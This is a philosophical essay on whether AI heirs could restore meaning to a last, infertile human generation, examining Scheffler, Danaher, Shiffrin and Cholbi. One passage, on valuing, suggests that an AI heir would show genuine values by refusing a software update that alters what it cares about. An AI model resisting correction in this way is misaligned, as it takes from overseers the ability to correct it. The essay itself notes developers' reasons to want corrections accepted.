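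However, people don't act as though they depend on later generations. In the 2026 surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, and reducing the risk of human extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Hiller similarly argues that people might take climate change more seriously if they expected to suffer the worst of it themselves. But Scheffler mainly claims that people depend on later generations, which they could do without being very keen to help them.

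The surveys also asked how likely human extinction was this century, and the median answer was 5% in both American samples and 15% among 143 Chinese participants. Presumably most of them still go to work, save for retirement and have children. This is weak evidence against Scheffler, because someone who puts the risk at 5% is still 95% confident that humanity will survive the century. None of these studies tested whether people who believed humanity was about to end would keep working.

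### What AI heirs could restore

Cancer research needs both time and patients. AI heirs could continue the research for centuries, but they couldn't supply patients, because machines don't get cancer.

Many people would still need a cancer cure for a while, because people in an infertile world would go on living for several decades and cancer is most common in old age. If AI systems found a cure within ten years, they would do an enormous amount of good, but only for people who were already alive, much as Scheffler's caregiver robots would. Once those people had died, no humans would be left to benefit from it.

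Scheffler's other example of a practical project is earthquake safety, and AI heirs are more likely to give this one its point back. An earthquake could destroy a computer as easily as kill a person. If the AI heirs were persons who could be harmed, they would need safe buildings, and an engineer who wanted to protect people from earthquakes might be glad to protect them too. Whether AI heirs could restore the point of a practical project therefore depends on whether they would have the need it meets, as they might with fair courts but would not with maternity leave.

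Open-ended inquiry has the best prospects of all. A cosmologist may not expect anyone to answer her question for two hundred years, so the end of humanity would threaten her work just as it would the cancer researcher's. But her work doesn't depend on there being patients to treat. She mainly wants somebody to find the answer, and AI heirs who could understand it would count as somebody. The same is true of much of mathematics, and perhaps of historical research, such as work on the history of the Bulgarian army.

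Other kinds of scholarship might not keep their value as well with AI heirs. Scheffler also mentions a political philosopher who loses confidence in the value of writing more articles about John Rawls's difference principle, which says, roughly, that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. AI heirs might read these articles with interest, but unless they had rich and poor of their own, their interest would be historical, like ours in feudal dues. The philosopher may have hoped that her work would make some society fairer.

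What AI heirs could restore to creative work depends on how they would respond to it. A composer in the last generation will have human listeners for some decades, and if Frankfurt is right, she has good reasons to compose even without them. AI heirs could add a much longer future in which someone plays her quartets and cares how they sound. If they only stored the recordings, her work would survive, but composers don't usually write just to have their work stored.

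AI heirs could continue some practices that exist partly to keep something going more easily than others. Chess or number theory could probably survive if AI systems replaced all the human participants. Home brewing would be harder to continue. An AI system could follow the recipe every autumn, but that would be a strange way to keep the tradition alive if nobody was ever going to drink the beer. A brewer who hoped there would be other brewers after her might reasonably feel that this didn't fulfill her hope.

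Projects on behalf of a nation or community are the hardest to restore. Someone who has spent her life keeping the Welsh language alive might be delighted that AI systems will go on speaking it to each other. But if she valued the language as a way to help the Welsh people survive and flourish, AI heirs would give her what she wanted only if they counted as Welsh. Speaking the language and admiring Welsh poets might not be enough to make them Welsh.

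If Wolf, Frankfurt and Johnston are mostly right, and the value of our activities depends only weakly on an afterlife, the last generation would have less need of AI heirs. The brewer would still have her beer and her friends, the cosmologist could still enjoy understanding what she could of the universe, and the composer could start writing again without knowing what the heirs would be like. Less would be lost if nobody built any heirs, or if they turned out not to care about anything. People might still want somebody to come after them, because the afterlife can matter in its own right even if little else depends on it. But the argument that our present activities need AI heirs to have a point would lose most of its force.

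## Danaher's argument for artificial offspring

John Danaher, of NUI Galway in Ireland, accepts Scheffler's view of how much people depend on an afterlife and concludes from it that people have a reason to start building artificial successors now, while they can still have children. His paper appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2018, and in 2017 he described it as an extended thought experiment. He does not defend Scheffler's predictions in depth, and he acknowledges that readers who don't share them are unlikely to find his argument moving.

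Danaher begins with an episode of *Star Trek* in which the android Data builds himself a daughter, Lal, who later dies because of a design fault. The writers want viewers to sympathise with Data's wish to be more human. Danaher thinks humans should instead wish to be more like Data and make artificial offspring of their own.

### The premises

His argument has five steps:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in people's present lives.
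2. People have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives their lives meaning.
3. So they have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to ensure a collective afterlife.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide a collective afterlife that sustains meaning.
5. So people have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher treats meaning as a matter of degree, so he can say that artificial offspring would add meaning to lives that already have plenty. He does not claim that people have a duty, all things considered, to create them, so someone could accept all five steps and still spend the money on malaria nets instead.

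Danaher's reason also comes from the lives of people who exist now. He agrees that it matters how the offspring fare, but his argument is about what the prospect of their existence would do for us. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues for something much more drastic, that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. Danaher is happy for people to keep having children and thinks the two kinds of offspring could coexist.

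Danaher uses "artificial" for anything that humans make, directly or indirectly, so Lal counts even though an android built her. "Offspring" is a less obvious word for such beings. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) describes Eric Schwitzgebel's view that our moral relation to conscious machines we created would be more like a parent's than a stranger's. Danaher does not require a parental bond, or even a childhood. His artificial offspring must perceive and act in the world much as humans do, care about similar things and pursue similar plans. They must also be less prone to disease and infirmity, though not immortal.

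Danaher then redefines the collective afterlife, which for Scheffler consists of other human beings, as the continued existence of "human-like beings", on earth or elsewhere in the universe, in conditions roughly like ours. This definition allows AI heirs to count, but it doesn't establish that they would give people what they wanted from human successors. To establish that, Danaher must argue that people don't specifically want their successors to be human.

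### Does the infertility scenario show that species is irrelevant?

Scheffler expects people to despair in the infertility scenario, even though nobody loses a child or a friend to an early death. Danaher infers that a future population doesn't have to be our biological descendants to sustain the meaning of our lives. That seems right, since a childless cosmologist's life could lose as much meaning as a grandmother's.

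Danaher then asks what future generations must share with us. He finds it implausible that they must belong to *Homo sapiens*. He prefers what he calls rough phenotypic equivalence, a phenotype being an organism's observable traits as opposed to its genes. Future beings would need ways of thinking, values and projects similar to ours, and a willingness to preserve and build on knowledge, art and other traditions.

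The infertility scenario doesn't support this second step. The people who are never born would all have been human, and most would have shared our general outlook, so the last generation could be despairing over the loss of humans or the loss of that outlook. Suppose a supporter who has never met any of the players is distraught because her football club is about to fold. She clearly cares about more than the individual players, but she might not be content to support another club that played the same style of football.

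Danaher may still be right that genes matter very little. Hardly anyone would feel cheated to learn that their great-grandchildren would have a slightly unusual genome. But people can care about descent without caring about DNA, just as someone can be proud of coming from a long line of fishermen without wondering which genes those fishermen passed on. Besides genes or an outlook, people may also want to share a history with whoever comes next.

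Danaher's definition leaves out this history. Astronomers in the infertile world might discover a distant planet whose inhabitants have minds, values and lives remarkably like ours, but will never learn that we existed. These aliens would satisfy the definition, so the last generation would have had a collective afterlife all along without knowing it. The discovery would be thrilling, but it seems unlikely that it would make the composer start writing music again.

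Danaher could reply that the successors must build on *our* knowledge and art, which AI heirs would do and the aliens would not. This amendment is sensible, but if the successors must be connected to us, he needs to explain why being built by humans is as good a connection as being born to them. He has not ruled out that many people would find it weaker.

### The doomsday case with artificial victims

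Danaher also adapts the doomsday scenario. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings like Data, with hopes similar to ours, and a meteor or a global computer virus will wipe them out thirty days after your death. He thinks this would cause about as much disquiet and despair as the original scenario, and concludes that people can be equally invested in an artificial afterlife.

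The rerun would certainly disturb people, but partly for reasons unrelated to an afterlife. The catastrophe kills a whole generation of persons. Hearing that a billion people on another planet were about to die would be horrifying even if nobody on earth had been relying on them to finish research begun here. Scheffler introduced the infertility scenario to remove this kind of horror, and Danaher's rerun brings it back.

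The artificial beings are also the only successors in the story, so people could be desperate for them to survive and still regard them as a poor substitute for human descendants. Similarly, passengers whose ship has sunk would be appalled to find a hole in the lifeboat, even though they would not have chosen it over the ship when they set out.

In a gentler version, the artificial beings would live out their normal span, but nobody could build more. None of them would die early, so if people still lost heart, we could be more confident that they wanted an artificial civilisation to continue and were not just sorry for the victims.

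Even that would not show that artificial beings could replace humans. To test this, we should imagine that everyone alive is infertile and compare three futures: one with no successors, one in which artificial offspring flourish, and one in which the infertility turns out to be temporary and humans continue as before. If people would go back to their research and music with artificial offspring to follow them, but not with no successors, then artificial offspring can restore at least some of what the end of humanity takes away. They are a full replacement only if people would be just as content with that future as with the one in which humans continue. Danaher compares the future in which artificial offspring flourish only with one in which they are destroyed.

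### Why artificial offspring might do better

Danaher thinks artificial offspring could improve on human descendants. They could have better minds, work without tiring and be less prone to distraction and weakness of will, so they would be more likely to finish the scientific, moral and artistic projects that people care about. He imagines their abilities staying close to the human range, because offspring far beyond it might lose interest in those projects.

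Artificial offspring could also last longer. The sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable, and humans are badly equipped to leave, because they need air, water, food and protection from radiation, and would die of old age on the way to another star. Artificial beings could avoid most of these problems. Philosophers disagree about whether the eventual end of everything makes life less meaningful, and Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler's view requires an endless supply of generations. Since an afterlife might have to be very long, Danaher proposes hedging by preferring a kind that could last that long.

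Danaher also thinks that making artificial offspring avoids some moral problems of having children. Women would not have to bear the burden of pregnancy, and the offspring need not inherit genetic disorders or depend on incompetent parents. He thinks artificial offspring would also partly avoid David Benatar's objection that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar points to the hunger, cold and pain in human lives, but an artificial being could have an alarm that warned it of damage without causing pain.

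Most of these advantages would make an afterlife better, but premise 4 is about how likely an afterlife is. Durability and space travel affect that likelihood, and so does the chance that nobody ever builds the offspring.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 50% chance of lasting as long as people need it to. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that somebody will build suitable artificial offspring and, if so, a 90% chance that the offspring will last. The artificial route then has only a 27% chance of success, even though the offspring are much sturdier than humans. It would still be a useful backup, because if the two routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 63.5%. Danaher's case for pursuing both routes is therefore stronger than his case that the artificial route is better.

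However, Danaher is too relaxed about the danger. In response to the worry that machines smarter than humans might threaten our existence, he says that people should proceed with care and that he is not asking them to put this project first. He treats the threat as a harm to weigh against the benefit. But if the machines killed everybody, they would also remove the human route to an afterlife. Suppose the project reduced humanity's chance of lasting from 50% to 30%. The chance that either route works would then be about 49%, slightly lower than if nobody had started, and by his own reasoning people would have a reason not to build the offspring. So he needs to show that the project is fairly safe before he can claim premise 4.

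His reply about wasted resources is no better. He points out that people already waste money on social media apps and, in some countries, on the military, but the same reasoning would excuse almost any project.

The moral advantages of creating artificial offspring over having children are real but smaller than they look. In his later work, Danaher suggests that people may have a duty of procreative beneficence towards robots. Jackson and Williams (2021) describe this, in the human case, as the idea that parents should select the possible child who is expected to have the best life. In *Social Good Versus Robot Well-Being*, they note that people will create robots with moral status only by deliberate design, so duties towards those robots would extend into the design process. Parents usually can't help it if their child has a miserable temperament, but engineers who gave an artificial person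 one would be seriously at fault. Early artificial offspring also may not work very well, as Lal's death illustrates.

### Would anybody be there?

If artificial offspring felt nothing, many people would doubt that they amounted to an afterlife. Danaher replies that artificial sentience is not impossible, and that nobody can observe another human's experiences either. We infer from our friends' behavior that they are conscious, and could infer the same about artificial offspring that behaved similarly. Danaher thinks we should worry no more about artificial offspring being philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that act exactly like people but experience nothing, than we do about our own descendants being zombies.

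Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, turns this reply into a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. If a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that has moral status, we should give it the same status. He allows that consciousness may ultimately give a being its moral status, and claims only that behaviour is sufficient evidence for it. When a reviewer asked about a confirmed zombie, he answered that a zombie could never be confirmed, because no evidence could outweigh its behaviour.

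This is more convincing as a rule for treating robots well than as a reason to rely on them as heirs. Being kind to a robot that feels nothing usually does little harm, while cruelty to one that can suffer is a serious wrong, so it makes sense to give robots the benefit of the doubt. But if robots are our only successors, wrongly assuming that they are conscious is a far worse mistake, because nobody will be left to hear music or experience anything else. Danaher can't dismiss this problem, because he prefers the version of Scheffler's view that requires the afterlife to exist, not just that people believe in it.

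We also have better evidence about other humans, who have brains like ours and share our evolutionary history. Danaher counts observable brain activity as behaviour in a broad sense, but a robot without anything like a brain could offer less of this evidence. Henry Shevlin proposes a different test, whether a machine is cognitively equivalent to humans or animals whose moral status we already recognise. Danaher notes in *What Matters for Moral Status* that his own strategy partly inspired Shevlin's. Passing both tests would give the last generation more reason for confidence than passing the behavioural test alone.

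Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are more willing to accept heirs without consciousness. They imagine robots that learn to copy particular people, including their voices, tastes and affections. They expect these robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are, and a world of them would keep only part of the value that humans give it. They think this would still be better than nothing, partly because the robots might restart life from chemicals and eventually bring back beings like us. But a composer who wants listeners might get very little from a robot that copied her neighbour perfectly without consciously hearing her music.

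### Bodies, vulnerability and inequality

Another objection comes from the theory of embodied cognition, which holds that our bodies shape how we think. If artificial offspring don't get ill or hungry, they may not share our values. Danaher answers that engineers could give them bodies that interact with the world much as ours do. He adds that seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering have little to do with biological needs, and that what the offspring can achieve might make up for anything they lack.

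Danaher's answer works well for knowledge, since someone who has never been hungry can still care about prime numbers. It works less well for art, because many songs are about desire, illness and growing old, though people may need to be fed before they have time to write them. Relieving suffering is also an awkward example, because if the offspring feel no pain and no humans are left, they could help injured animals but not each other. Each frailty Danaher removes makes the offspring sturdier, but it also leaves them with less in common with us.

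Vulnerability raises a similar problem. Some philosophers think vulnerability is essential to the good of raising children, and Scheffler thinks our values depend on it more generally. *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* discusses Daniel Dennett's argument that an artificial consciousness without human vulnerability and mortality would be indifferent to human values. But it also suggests that a practically immortal being might be better at thinking about the welfare of many generations. Danaher replies that artificial offspring could still suffer attacks, accidents and power failures. This seems a good reply if they could be permanently lost, but an android with a recent backup would have much less to fear from an accident.

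Danaher makes two replies to the suggestion that we improve human beings instead. He says that humans who had overcome enough of their frailties would be manufactured products and therefore equivalent to artificial offspring, and that tinkering with complicated human bodies is riskier than building from scratch. The first reply doesn't fit well with his definitions, because he earlier treats genetically engineered children as a borderline case and sets them aside. It also overlooks that someone who cares about human descent might prefer an enhanced great-granddaughter because she would still have human parents. The second reply is stronger, but early artificial persons could also suffer from botched experiments.

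Finally, artificial offspring might become a servant class or look down on us. Danaher answers the first worry by pointing out that children born through fertility treatment, surrogacy and embryo selection have not become an inferior class. He says moral status should depend on what someone is like now, not on how they came to exist. That principle is attractive, but it doesn't make artificial offspring as good an afterlife as human descendants. I may have hopes for my own son that I don't have for a stranger's son, even though they have the same moral status.

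Danaher answers the second worry by citing the growing acceptance that disabled people are different rather than inferior. This is encouraging, but disabled people won much of that acceptance through their own campaigns, and humans might have less success against beings better at politics than they are. The problem would be temporary, though, if humanity were dying out anyway.

### How close are the AI systems of 2026?

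Danaher models artificial offspring on Data, who has a body, colleagues and a job on a starship. The best-known AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which learn from human writing. They do well on the conversational part of his test. Closer To Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* describes them as imitating human verbal behaviour and cognition with great sophistication. According to Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?*, researchers have announced that one passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. Danaher describes ethical behaviourism as the ethical equivalent of that test. In 2018 he thought that robots might soon reach the threshold for moral status, if they had not already.

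But Closer To Truth also points out that the apparently sophisticated behaviour of language models comes from our own. If a visitor from another planet described grief movingly, we would have some reason to think it had grieved. A language model has learned from many human descriptions of grief, so it might write an equally moving one whether or not it had ever felt anything. In *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider says that models like ChatGPT are not conscious, though she thinks some other existing AI systems are serious candidates for consciousness.

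Danaher's artificial offspring also need to care about things and pursue plans of their own. A chatbot can give excellent advice on planting an orchard, but this doesn't show that it would mind if the trees died. AI systems that carry out long tasks come closer because they do pursue plans, but they mostly take their goals from people. It's unclear what they would do if nobody gave them a task.

Today's systems are also far less robust than Data. They run in data centres that people power, cool and repair, so they would stop working soon after humans disappeared. Lavazza and Vilaça thought in 2024 that AI was a long way from producing its own energy, unless it could build high-performance robots from scratch. Until AI can keep itself running, the artificial route to an afterlife depends on the human one and is much less reliable.

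Danaher thinks people can benefit from artificial offspring without living to see them, as long as humanity is committed to creating them and very likely to succeed. Progress in AI since 2018 has made success more likely, but humanity has made no such commitment, and companies mostly build AI to do work for their customers. Some people in the industry do talk about succession. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a dinner in Silicon Valley whose host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically. But he was looking forward to uploading their own minds rather than making somebody new.

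## Preserving valued things and preserving valuing

An AI system could keep every musical score, theorem and museum intact for ten million years without caring about any of them. That would give the last generation of humans a good part of what they wanted if they wanted the things they loved to survive them, but very little if they wanted somebody to go on loving things.

### Valuing a thing and wanting it to last

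Scheffler sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. Suppose a woman says she values the medieval church in her village but wouldn't mind if it fell down next week. We would suspect that she only believes the church is valuable and doesn't value it herself. Someone who did value it might raise money to repair the roof. She can't do that after she dies, and Scheffler thinks wills and bequests matter to people largely because they seem to offer a way of looking after things after death. Scheffler (2018) argues in *Why worry about future generations?* that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future depend on this conservative disposition, the desire to preserve what we value.

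Scheffler allows that someone might value a thing without minding whether it survives past the moment, though he thinks such cases must be very special. They may be more common than he suggests. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, gives the example of childhood, which can be a valuable stage of life even though it would be misguided to want to remain a child forever. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, mentions sandcastles and chalk drawings on pavements, which we may be sorry to lose but have no reason to keep permanently. However, someone who loves sandcastles usually wants people to go on building them, so Scheffler could say that she wants the activity to last. An AI system that only preserved one sandcastle for ten thousand years would not give her what she wants.

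In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. We may value a statue for being that particular statue, or for its special relation to us, for example because our grandmother carved it. In a passage Nebel quotes, Cohen says that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated the first as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". The bias isn't absolute, according to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, so a large enough improvement might still justify the swap.

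Nebel points out that Cohen thinks the reason to preserve a thing comes from its own value, while Scheffler thinks the reason also depends on somebody's valuing it. Suppose AI heirs inherit Chartres cathedral and don't care about it. On Cohen's view they would still have a reason to mend the roof, but on Scheffler's they would have little or none. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Scheffler's 2025 book *One Life to Lead* in the London Review of Books, quotes him as granting that everyone has generic reasons to treat valuable things in certain ways. Those reasons might stop the heirs from tearing down the cathedral for its stone, but people who love a building do much more for it than that. If Scheffler is right, a generation that wants its buildings looked after should want heirs who love those buildings.

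### Shiffrin's alternative

Seana Shiffrin, a commentator in the 2013 book, broadly accepts the afterlife conjecture but explains it differently. According to a reader's notes on her comment, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?* (2014), she thinks doomsday dismays us because it would end the human practice of "acting on reasons and of valuing", not because it would destroy particular projects.

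Part of Shiffrin's case is that some valuable things need to end. Nebel credits her with suggesting that a conversation or musical performance that went on for ever would be less valuable, or would no longer be the same thing. Values also change, and people can find it hard to see the old ones go, yet not despair. Shiffrin thinks doomsday is different because valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons". When a town replaces its trams with buses because the buses reach more villages, people who loved the trams lose something, but they can see why. Nobody could give them that kind of reason for the destruction caused by an asteroid.

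She is more welcoming to nonhuman successors than Scheffler is in his footnote. If a rational species came after us and "appreciated what we valued and why", she would find the end of humanity less troubling than doomsday. She also imagines discovering that aliens created us very recently and planted the evidence of a human past. She thinks this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as learning that humanity has no future. The example suggests that people care less about having a history than about having successors, but it doesn't show that any successors will do, regardless of whether they share our history.

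To see how far she is right, suppose the last generation must choose between leaving behind its libraries and concert halls in perfect order, with nobody to use them, and leaving behind AI persons who love music and argue about mathematics but have lost every record of our work in either. Many people would probably choose the AI persons, although it would hurt to lose Schubert. The AI persons could write new music, but the empty buildings couldn't produce anyone to use them.

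But keeping valuing alive can't be enough either. If the AI persons cared passionately about counting the craters on Mercury and thought everything humans did was a distraction from it, the practice of valuing would thrive, but that wouldn't help the composer in the last generation. In her remark about successors, Shiffrin also requires them to appreciate what we valued. The cancer researcher, who wants patients to get well, is another difficult case for her.

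Scheffler replied to Shiffrin in the same book. Cholbi reads the reply as a partial retreat, in which Scheffler seems to treat conservatism as less fundamental to people's reactions to extinction than he had before. If Cholbi is right, the retreat does little to weaken Scheffler's position, because the afterlife conjecture is about what people would lose confidence in, and it could be true whether he or Shiffrin has the better explanation.

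### Whether an AI system could value anything

If Shiffrin is even partly right, it matters whether AI heirs could value things themselves. Scheffler's definition of valuing has several parts, some of which look easier for a machine than others, and he says only that valuing *normally* involves them all. A depressed woman may feel nothing when her choir sings well, and we would still say she values the choir, but its singing used to delight her and may do so again. It would be much harder to say that a system values something if it had never felt anything.

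An AI heir would have to believe that the quartets were valuable, not just say so. A chatbot that praises Brahms to his admirers and criticises him to everyone else has no opinion of Brahms. An heir would need to maintain its judgement under mere pressure, revise it in response to good arguments, and apply it when making other judgements, such as which pieces deserved more rehearsal. An AI with stable dispositions could probably do all this. People keep their beliefs while they are asleep, so a belief needn't be conscious at the time, although some philosophers think only a being capable of consciousness can have beliefs.

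The heir would also have to treat facts about the quartets as reasons for acting. A humidifier responds to dry air, but it can't weigh the violins against anything else. An AI system could notice that the ink on a manuscript was fading, work out several ways to save it and give up another project to pay for the best one. But it would have to do this for the sake of the music, not just because its instructions mentioned the manuscript. One test would be whether it also tried to save a manuscript that the instructions had left out. Scheffler compares a life without values to that of a wanton, Harry Frankfurt's term for an agent who acts on his desires without caring which of them are worth acting on. Even a clever system would be much like a wanton if it pursued whatever goal it had last received.

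Scheffler also argues in his 2025 book that valuing is selective. As Nagel reports in the London Review of Books, Scheffler thinks one "cannot value everything", because valuing a thing means seeing reasons to care for it that one doesn't see for other things of the same kind and equal value. A system that guarded every file with equal care, whether it held a late Beethoven quartet or a parking ticket, would be a good archive but wouldn't value anything in particular. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Scheffler says that much of the pressure to form values comes from having so little time, and that we have little or no idea what would matter to immortal beings. AI heirs that didn't age would still have limited electricity and couldn't rehearse everything at once. But they could postpone anything indefinitely, so they might never have to decide how much they cared about it.

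Emotion is the hardest part of valuing to supply without consciousness. On Scheffler's account of grief, which Nagel's review describes, the death of someone we love interrupts our plans and fixes our attention on them, until we gradually recover our commitment to leading our lives. An AI heir could go through something similar. If a fire destroyed a manuscript, the heir might drop its other work, keep returning to the loss, and only slowly resume its plans. The Stoics thought that emotions were judgements, and if they were right, this might amount to grief. William James thought that an emotion was the feeling of changes in one's body. On his view, it wouldn't be grief unless the heir had something like a body and could feel changes in it.

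Danaher's ethical behaviourism would let us treat such behaviour as real grief, but the heir might only be reproducing what people had written about grieving, as a language model might. Behaviour that the heir hadn't learned from people would be better evidence, but heirs brought up on human culture might show little of it.

Vulnerability is another reason to think that valuing requires consciousness. Scheffler says that when we value things we "give hostages to fortune", because our emotions and plans then depend on what happens to them. If a system feels nothing, it is hard to see how losing those things could be bad for it. The fire would only change its schedule. Such a system could still carry out our wishes conscientiously, but it would not have the kind of stake in the music that the composer had.

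The remaining element of valuing is regarding one's emotions as merited. If someone offered the choir enthusiast a pill to stop her minding the council's cuts, she would probably refuse it, because she thinks the cuts are worth minding. An AI heir could show a similar attitude by refusing a software update that would stop it caring about the quartets. Scheffler thinks our values are ours partly because we are committed to keeping them, so a system that would accept any update would hardly have values in his sense. This is a problem for developers, who have good reasons to want AI systems to accept corrections as long as there are people to make them. And if the system felt nothing, it would have no emotions to regard as merited, whatever it said about the update.

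### Four futures for an orchestra

Suppose an orchestra has three hundred pieces in its repertoire, including the four Brahms symphonies and an overture by a local schoolteacher that it plays every December. Its last players are in their seventies and are discussing what to ask of the AI systems that will outlive them.

The systems could just keep the repertoire as an archive of scores, recordings and the players' pencil marks. This would have some value. Bach's *St Matthew Passion* had been largely neglected for decades when Mendelssohn revived it in 1829, which he could do only because people had kept the music. But a revival also needs someone like Mendelssohn who wants to perform the work. If nobody will ever want to play or hear the symphonies again, the players will have preserved them as little more than objects in a collection.

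The players could instead ask for performances by systems that don't care about music. Every Thursday the machines would play Brahms perfectly to an empty hall. If conservatism is about keeping activities going, this is better than the archive, since music is still being played. But it is hard to feel much enthusiasm for it. An indifferent system plays the slow movement at a certain speed because that is the speed in its file, and if the file were corrupt, it might play the movement backwards. Detailed enough instructions could prevent that, though, and the players might find it difficult to tell the indifferent performances from devoted ones.

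Systems that cared about the music would rehearse it, disagree about the slow movement and be pleased when it went well. They would also have favourites, and might play the Third Symphony every year but let the schoolteacher's overture drop. The indifferent systems would keep playing all three hundred pieces in rotation indefinitely, so the systems that cared might preserve less of the repertoire. The schoolteacher, if she is still living, might prefer the indifferent systems, but most of the players would probably prefer the ones that cared and think it normal for some overtures to be neglected.

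Finally, the systems might listen to Brahms, understand why people loved him and then write music they liked better. On Cohen's view, losing Brahms would be regrettable even if the new music was superior. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their results are, can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The new music would then have to be good enough to make up for the history it lacked. But the choice is less stark than with the statue, because the systems could play their own music and keep the old scores, as human orchestras do when they take up a new composer. The players might mind much more if the systems had never liked Brahms at all and dropped him as soon as the last human died.

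### When change becomes abandonment

The players can't reasonably insist that nothing should change, since human musicians would have changed the repertoire too, and there is no set percentage of Brahms below which the orchestra has been abandoned. How the change comes about seems to matter more. Shiffrin's phrase about bad reasons suggests asking whether the successors gave things up for reasons that earlier people could have recognised. If Spaniards stop going to bullfights because they now object to how the bulls are treated, their great-grandparents could at least have followed the argument. But AI heirs who were deaf to melody because of a fault in training would not have given it up for any reason.

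Each generation might make small changes to what it inherited, all for good reasons, and after forty generations nothing the composer loved would be left. She might not feel abandoned if the fortieth generation could still explain what she had seen in the string quartet, as a lapsed Catholic can explain what Mass means to her mother. If it couldn't, knowing that each change had been reasonable would be little comfort to her.

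The values of AI heirs might also change much faster than human values do. People usually take decades to lose interest in a kind of music, and some older people are still around to object. A single update could alter every copy of an AI system at once, leaving no dissenters.

Some changes might be reversible. Nebel discusses All Souls College, Oxford, which Cohen liked to cite as something worth preserving. Suppose the college admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and then has a chance to undo it all. Cohen would surely want to undo it, but a rule of preserving whatever valuable thing exists now gives the college some reason to remain a record label. It seems better to tie conservatism to what people value, as Scheffler does, but that supports restoring the old college only if somebody still values it. Similarly, AI heirs who had lost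 their taste for music by accident could try to recover it if they wished they still had it. If they lost that wish too, they would see no reason to try, even if the scores survived. To that extent, Shiffrin is right that the loss of valuing goes deeper than the loss of any particular thing.

### Whether the afterlife conjecture needs conservatism

Cholbi argues that people could have just as much reason to hope for a collective afterlife without being conservative in Scheffler's sense. He first questions whether valuing something involves wanting to preserve it. Someone who says "I value this, but I don't want to preserve it" doesn't seem confused about what valuing is. "I want to preserve this, but I don't value it" does sound confused, so Cholbi finds it more plausible that wanting to preserve something involves valuing it. The caretaker machines tune the pianos and value nothing, but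 Cholbi could answer that they aren't a counterexample because they don't *want* to preserve the pianos, which seems right. In that case, we can't tell whether a machine values a piano by watching the machine tune it.

Cholbi argues that even the more plausible connection doesn't require Scheffler's outlook. Someone might think that only experiences have value and that we should do whatever has the best results. She can want choral singing to continue because more singing means more valuable experiences, without caring whether it links the past to the future. Cholbi also discusses what the philosopher Galen Strawson calls Episodics, people who don't think of themselves as extending far into the past or future and tend not to see their lives as stories. They don't need successors to complete a story, but they can still hope that humanity survives because the world will be better if it does.

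Cholbi has probably shown that conservatism isn't the only reason for wanting humanity to continue. His argument gives less support to the afterlife conjecture, which is about losing confidence in present activities. The person he describes has a good reason to regret that billions of happy lives will never happen. She also has a reason to give up cancer research, because few patients will live to benefit from it. But a concert next Thursday would be as enjoyable as ever, so it is unclear why humanity's approaching end should make it seem less worth giving.

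The outlook also has trouble explaining an asymmetry that Shiffrin describes. We are troubled that there might be no valuing after humans, but not that there was none before them. On the outlook Cholbi describes, one moment is as good as another for realising value, so the absence of valuing before humans should be as regrettable as its absence after them. Cholbi could reply that nobody can do anything about the past. Scheffler makes a similar point about pain in his 2025 book, saying that only the future is in our "deliberative landscape".

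Anyone who does share this outlook should care a great deal about whether AI heirs are conscious and hardly at all about whether they like Brahms. Heirs who took great pleasure in music Brahms would have detested would be as good as heirs who took the same pleasure in his symphonies. If the heirs felt nothing, even their most faithful performance of his Fourth Symphony would be worth no more than not performing it.

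## AI systems as an audience and as those who remember us

People who hope that somebody will go on loving music may also hope that somebody will listen to theirs. Scheffler thinks creative and scholarly work relies on a future audience, and that audience can be an imagined one. Stendhal had few readers in his lifetime, but he predicted that people would understand him around 1880, long after his death. An unread poet in the last human generation couldn't console herself this way if nobody would be left to read her. If there were AI heirs, she could still think that her best readers don't exist yet.

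### What an audience can supply

An audience can take in a work, understand it, be moved by it, and judge it in a way that matters to its maker. Audiences often do some of these without the others. Tourists at a comedy club may hear every joke and understand none of them. A jealous rival can understand a proof perfectly and take no pleasure in it. A toddler might dance happily to a string quartet, but his approval would mean little to the composer as a judgment of the work.

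An AI heir that felt nothing could supply part of this, and how much that part is worth depends on the work. A mathematician mostly wants someone to follow her proof, find the gap if there is one, and use the result. An unfeeling heir could do all of that, and it might be enough for her. A comedian would be much worse off. The heir might explain why each joke works and predict which would have got the biggest laugh, but if it had never found anything funny, she would in effect have no audience. A novelist is somewhere in between. An heir could follow her plot and notice that the narrator is lying, but it is harder to say whether it could fully understand a chapter about homesickness without ever having missed anything.

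Consciousness would let AI heirs feel appreciation for human art, but wouldn't guarantee that they did. Heirs with rich inner lives might still find string quartets dull. Or their experiences might be so unlike ours that they enjoyed a novel for reasons its author would find baffling.

### Whose praise counts

David Hume noticed that praise pleases us far more when it comes from people we esteem. In his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), G. W. F. Hegel developed a related thought through a story about two people who fight because each wants the other to acknowledge him as an independent self. One gives in and becomes the other's servant. The master gets all the deference he could want, but it is worth very little to him because it comes from someone he treats as a tool.

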